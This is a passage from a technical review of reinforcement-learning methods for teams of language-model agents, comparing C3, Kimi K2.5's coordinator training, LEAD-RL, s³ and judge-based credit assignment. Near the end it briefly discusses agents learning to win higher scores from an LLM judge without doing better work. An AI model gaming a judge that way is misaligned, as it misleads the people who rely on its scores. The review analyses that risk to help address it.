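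The 512-token limit makes the size of the gains hard to interpret. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scores 88.5% on MATH500, more than any trained team in the table. Many of the failures at 512 tokens must therefore come from running out of tokens rather than from weak mathematical ability. The teams may have learned mainly to write solutions short enough to fit the limit. C3 is well suited to teaching this, because it directly compares finished and unfinished solutions that follow the same plan.

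The token limit may also explain part of the 21-point gap between the single agent and MAPPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the team's structure. Two agents can write up to 1,024 tokens between them, twice as many as one. Zeng and colleagues found that extra room to write accounted for much of the benefit of a team.

All the methods had the same token limit, so the experiment is still a fair test of which one learns fastest in that setting. But the 8-point lead doesn't reliably show how much a team with enough room to write would gain from better credit assignment. At 2,048 tokens, C3's gains are smaller, and training can add at most 11.5 points to the untrained model's score.

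The lead also depends on team size. The earlier version added a verifier as a third agent and kept the total at eight scored runs.

| Method | MATH500, two agents | MATH500, three agents |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 62.1 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 78.6 |

With three agents, C3's lead over MAPPO shrinks from 13.5 points to 2.8. This fits the fall in reliability, since the same budget has to cover more decision points and the first message has less effect on the result. MAGRPO got much worse with the third agent, falling to 79.6% on CMATH, below the starting model's 92.8%, so its training probably became unstable. C3's larger lead over MAGRPO with three agents is therefore weak evidence that precise credit becomes more valuable as teams grow.

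The two-agent chain is close to the best case for C3, because the plan is one message away from the final answer, the solutions need no repeated runs, and a fixed rule can restore everything the agents read. The earlier version reports no comparable gain on programming. C3 scored 7.1% on MBPP+, a set of Python problems, where the starting model had scored 8.7%. To use C3 on a team that edits files over dozens of turns, a trainer would have to restore the files as well as the text, carry out much longer runs and detect much smaller effects.

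## Kimi K2.5: training the coordinator while the other agents stay fixed

Training only one agent is a simpler way to deal with credit assignment and non-stationarity than C3's method of re-running conversations. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in January 2026. K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel. It is the only industrial system in Zhang's survey of team training whose developers have disclosed training the coordinator by reinforcement learning.

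### One agent learns and the rest stay fixed

The coordinator can search, browse and run code itself. It also has one tool that creates a sub-agent with its own instructions and another that sends a sub-agent a task. Several sub-agents can work at once, and each returns a single message. In one demonstration, K2.5 received 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all. It gave each recording to a separate sub-agent, which noted the main events and the times when the player gained a level. K2.5 then built a web page from the results.

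During training, the sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives two reasons: training all the agents together can be unstable, and the final result is a poor measure of how well each sub-agent did its work.

The coordinator's update is the usual policy gradient, summed over its own messages only. A sub-agent's report appears in the coordinator's history just as a search result would, so the trainers don't have to divide any reward among the sub-agents. The sub-agents' policies also stay fixed, so the coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The trainers start with small sub-agents to save computation and later switch to larger ones, which changes the coordinator's environment, but they control when this happens.

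Freezing doesn't remove the noise that sub-agents add to the reward. If the coordinator sends perfect instructions to three sub-agents that each succeed 80% of the time, and the task needs all three results, the team succeeds only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time. Training then penalizes perfect instructions in about half the rollouts. Many failures will be the sub-agents' fault, but the update attributes them all to the coordinator's decisions. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a Moonshot AI help page, claims that freezing makes all credit and responsibility belong to those decisions, but this is true only of how the update assigns them. Freezing also doesn't show which of the coordinator's own decisions mattered.

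### Bonuses that fade out

A coordinator that delegates badly at first may stop delegating altogether, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. K2.5's reward therefore includes two temporary bonuses:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, the second rewards the share of subtasks they finish, and the third scores the final result. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training.

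For example, suppose a coordinator solves 50% of tasks alone but only 40% when it delegates. If only task success is rewarded, training pushes it to work alone before its delegation can improve. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating to 0.6. If practice then raises its success with delegation to 70%, it will keep delegating after the bonus is gone. If the bonus ends before delegation succeeds more than 50% of the time, the coordinator will go back to working alone. MAGRPO's coding reward includes a similar bonus for using the helper, but that bonus never fades, so the final agents are still trained partly to earn it.

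The second bonus is meant to stop the coordinator from creating pointless sub-agents just to collect the first. It can't do this alone, because sub-agents can easily finish trivial subtasks. Removing both bonuses by the end of training is probably the stronger safeguard.

### Counting only the slowest branch

K2.5's training also limits the number of *critical steps*, an estimate of how long a task takes when sub-agents work in parallel. In each stage $t$, the coordinator either uses a tool or launches a group of sub-agents, and only the slowest member of the group counts:

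$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Suppose the coordinator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to check the result. The team takes 54 steps in total but only 32 critical steps. If the coordinator divided the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps, the critical steps would fall to 20.

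A fourth sub-agent that repeated 15 steps of another sub-agent's work would leave the count at 20. Zhang describes the measure as penalizing this kind of false parallelism, but under the formula a redundant sub-agent raises the count only if it is the slowest. The measure therefore encourages the coordinator to finish quickly but does not discourage wasted computation.

The training tasks also favour delegation, because they include searches across many sources, long documents and large downloads, which one agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. The prompts never tell the model to use sub-agents. Accuracy and the number of sub-agents working in parallel both rose during training.

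### Results from the production system

The table shows K2.5's scores with and without sub-agents. BrowseComp tasks involve finding facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch tasks involve collecting long lists of facts. Moonshot's own benchmark includes bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
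| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Much of the team's gain on BrowseComp may come from more room for text. In the first column, K2.5 fails any task whose history outgrows its context window. When K2.5 alone can discard the history and continue, it scores 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team. The team can also search more, since the coordinator gets up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100.

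On WideSearch, the team of agents reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. The technical report describes this as execution time, while Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into saved time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test of coordinators, K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time through parallel work, so the number of sub-agents running at once doesn't show how well a coordinator divides the work.

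These results show that the finished system works, but they don't show how much the coordinator's training contributed, which would require a comparison with an untrained coordinator using the same sub-agents. They also don't show whether freezing the sub-agents was the right choice, which would require a comparison with a team whose sub-agents also learn. Zhang notes that the public information isn't enough to reproduce the training.

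Moonshot seems to have kept the method. It released K2.6 in April 2026 with support for up to 300 sub-agents, and its swarm now runs on Kimi K3. The help page still says that only the coordinator learns, but this product description may repeat the account of K2.5. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) covers reinforcement learning without mentioning sub-agents. The help page also lists BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a team, far below those in the technical report, and doesn't identify the model tested.

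### What frozen sub-agents cannot learn

A coordinator with frozen partners can only find the best way to use them as they are. In the climbing game, for example, agent 1 could get the payoff of 11 only if its partner were frozen on A.

K2.5's coordinator can influence its sub-agents through the instructions it writes for them. It can ask them to list their sources or report what they couldn't confirm, but it can't make them better at following such requests. The AT-GRPO experiments on small models suggest that learning to use a partner's messages can matter a great deal. Updating the agents in turn, as ReMA does, would let the sub-agents learn too.

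Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From Delegation to Coordination* that if the newly trained model later plays both coordinator and sub-agent, the coordinator will work with different sub-agents from the ones it trained with. This could affect K2.5, whose sub-agents in the tests are also based on K2.5.

### LEAD-RL: labelling each sub-agent's report

Wu and colleagues instead train both roles from the same rollouts, using shared weights. Their method, LEAD-RL, runs each question four times, with up to 16 sub-agents per run, and compares the final answers as GRPO does. The coordinator gets the team's advantage, $A$. Each sub-agent's advantage also depends on how a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels its report:

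- **Helpful** reports give accurate information, supported by evidence, that moves the research forward.
- **Harmful** reports make confident claims that would seriously mislead the coordinator.
- **Neutral** reports are everything else, including cautious failed searches and unsupported guesses that happen to be right.

The judge reads the question, the correct answer, and the sub-agent's instructions, search results and report, but not the team's final answer. If the judge labels a report helpful or harmful with a stated confidence below 0.8, the trainer treats the report as neutral.

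A report can be helpful without containing the answer. In one example, the question describes a 1980s cricket match by details such as an unusual dismissal and run-outs, and asks for the number of extra runs. The coordinator found five possible matches and gave each to a different sub-agent, with the same checklist. Four sub-agents reported that their matches didn't fit, and the fifth reported that its match was the right one, with 34 extra runs. Under the judge's instructions, a well-supported report that rules out a plausible match counts as helpful. Leaving out such a report might not have changed the answer, in which case SHARP would give it no marginal credit.

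The labels remove some updates and leave others unchanged. If one of four rollouts succeeds, a sub-agent gets the following advantages before scaling.

| Label | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

The trainer then multiplies these values by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, and divides them by the number of sub-agents with nonzero advantage in the rollout. Creating more sub-agents therefore doesn't increase their total influence on the update.

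Wu and colleagues describe the labels as a filter, since the only reward is for a correct final answer. But on average the labels act as a reward too. Take a report that has no effect on the answer. With a neutral label, its positive and negative advantages cancel over many rollouts. With a helpful label, only the positive ones remain. If the team succeeds with probability $p$, their average before scaling is approximately

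$$p \cdot \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.5 when the team succeeds half the time. A harmful label gives −0.5. Training therefore favours reports that the judge calls helpful, even when they don't help the team.

### A controlled comparison with frozen sub-agents

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of training on Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active per token. All three started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on example rollouts. The table shows their results on BrowseComp.

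| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Coordinator only, frozen sub-agents | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

LEAD-RL beat training with frozen sub-agents by 3.1 points and training with shared credit by 2.5. The other two methods left the model less accurate than it was before training. With shared credit, the proportion of helpful reports also fell by 6 points, as we would expect if training often penalized good reports because the team failed.

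LEAD-RL's gain over the starting model is only 1.0 point. BrowseComp has about 1,270 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points during training on the smaller validation set used to choose the final version, but most of that gain didn't carry over to the full benchmark. Learning from examples had already raised the model's score with sub-agents by 14.5 points, from 58.0%.

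The drop in critical steps is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. LEAD-RL used 39% fewer critical steps than the starting model and 24% fewer than shared credit, though its reward has no term for speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the coordinator has less to check when reports are more reliable, but they haven't measured this directly.

Each method had only one training run. LEAD-RL's lasted 60 updates, compared with 35 for frozen sub-agents and 34 for shared credit, so it had more training and more versions to choose from. At update 30, smoothed accuracy on the training questions was 55.2% for LEAD-RL, 55.1% for shared credit and 50.1% for frozen sub-agents. The labels had made almost no difference to accuracy by then, but LEAD-RL's rollouts already took 42% fewer critical steps than those with shared credit. The evidence that the labels make research more efficient is therefore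 stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy.

The comparison also doesn't test Moonshot's full method, because the run with frozen sub-agents rewarded only the final answer, without the early bonuses for delegating. If the updated model played both roles in the final test, part of that run's drop could come from the mismatch Wu and colleagues describe. The result is still evidence that freezing alone isn't enough to make training reliable.

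M-GRPO (2025) also trains a coordinator and its sub-agents together, but gives each role its own weights and its own group comparison. Rollouts vary in how often they call sub-agents, so the trainer adjusts each batch to contain a fixed number of sub-agent records. M-GRPO also did better than a version with frozen sub-agents on benchmarks including GAIA. These comparisons suggest that sub-agents can learn something useful during joint training, but both involve research tasks, and their models are much smaller than K2.5.

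### s³: a team with no coordinator

In *s³*, Jha and colleagues go further by removing the coordinator. Four copies of one model work on separate copies of a task and decide for themselves when to send or read messages. All four change with every update. The team's reward is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its tokens earns 0.875. Failed teams pay nothing for their tokens, because charging them would reward giving up early.

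In the first task, each agent receives a private number, and the team has to return all the numbers in order. This gets harder as the team grows. If an agent receives each teammate's number 90% of the time, it gets the full list $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time in a team of four, but only $0.9^{15} \approx 21\%$ in a team of 16. In the second task, the agents look for an exit in a branching set of rooms. Any agent can find it alone, but the agents can use messages to avoid searching the same rooms.

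With eight agents, twice as many as in training, the trained teams solved more than 25 times as many of the number problems as the strongest alternative. A ratio this large usually means the alternative solved very few, so it overstates the teams' absolute performance. In the search task, communication cut repeated work by nearly half. The teams beat the same number of agents working alone by up to 9.4 percentage points, given equal training and testing budgets.

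When each agent instead earned a reward only for its own success, the teams did not learn to coordinate. Messages use tokens, which lowered the sender's reward, so an agent gained nothing by helping a teammate. This result supports Liu and colleagues' case for a shared reward with evidence from an experiment rather than a matrix game.

The results also show that agents can learn to coordinate while all their partners are learning. The models are small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks are short and easy to score. No comparison froze some agents while training the others, so the results don't show whether freezing would have made training easier or harder.

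### Using a language model to assign credit

LEAD-RL's judge decides only whether a sub-agent receives the team's advantage. In MAPPA (2026), a language model scores every action, so a rollout with 20 actions produces 20 training signals instead of one. In LangMARL (2026), a model assigns credit by reviewing what happened and writing feedback for each agent, which guides changes to the agent's instructions. This feedback can explain what went wrong, such as a search that used the wrong year, but it doesn't provide a number that a policy gradient can use directly.

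All three depend on the judge's opinion of a message, while C3 measures what happens after the message. A judge can assess a message without running the team again, and can recognize good work that the team failed to use. The judge can also be wrong, and how much damage this does depends on the method's design. In LEAD-RL, a wrong label can cancel an individual update but can't reverse it. When the judge's score is itself the reward, a wrong score can turn a penalty into a reward.

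Random errors in the judge's labels mostly average out, but even a modest, consistent preference can give a style of report as much advantage as a real improvement in the team's work. Suppose two styles contain the same information, but the judge labels one helpful 40% of the time and the other 30%. If the team succeeds half the time, LEAD-RL's labels give the first style an extra average advantage of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. Under a shared reward, a style would have to raise the team's success rate by 2.5 percentage points to get the same advantage.

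Some of the judge's errors come from its input. LEAD-RL's judge gets at most 8,000 characters of evidence per report, so it may label a correct claim neutral because the supporting passage was cut. It also relies on the benchmark's answer. In the SHARP example about the governor of Virginia, that answer was wrong, so this judge could label the accurate report harmful.

Judging takes less compute than running the team again, but each LEAD-RL update uses 128 rollouts with up to 16 sub-agents each, so the judge may have to read 2,048 reports. At two reports per request, that is up to 1,024 requests. The judge has 1.6 trillion parameters, far more than the model it trains, and scores 75.3% on BrowseComp with the same tools and sub-agents. Some of LEAD-RL's improvement may come from learning a stronger model's standards for good research. A company training its best model may not have a stronger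 one to use as a judge.

Agents can also learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work, for example by sounding more thorough or choosing claims that are easier to support. LEAD-RL limits this by requiring evidence from the sub-agent's searches and treating uncertain cases as neutral. For open-ended tasks, Moonshot scores K2.5 with several sets of judging criteria, so the model can't succeed by satisfying only one.

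The rise in helpful reports under LEAD-RL doesn't show whether these protections worked, because the judge that trained the agents also labelled the reports in the test. Re-running the coordinator, as C3 does, would be a better check. Researchers could replace a report labelled helpful with another that the same sub-agent might have written, run the coordinator to completion several times with each, and see whether the original leads to more correct answers.
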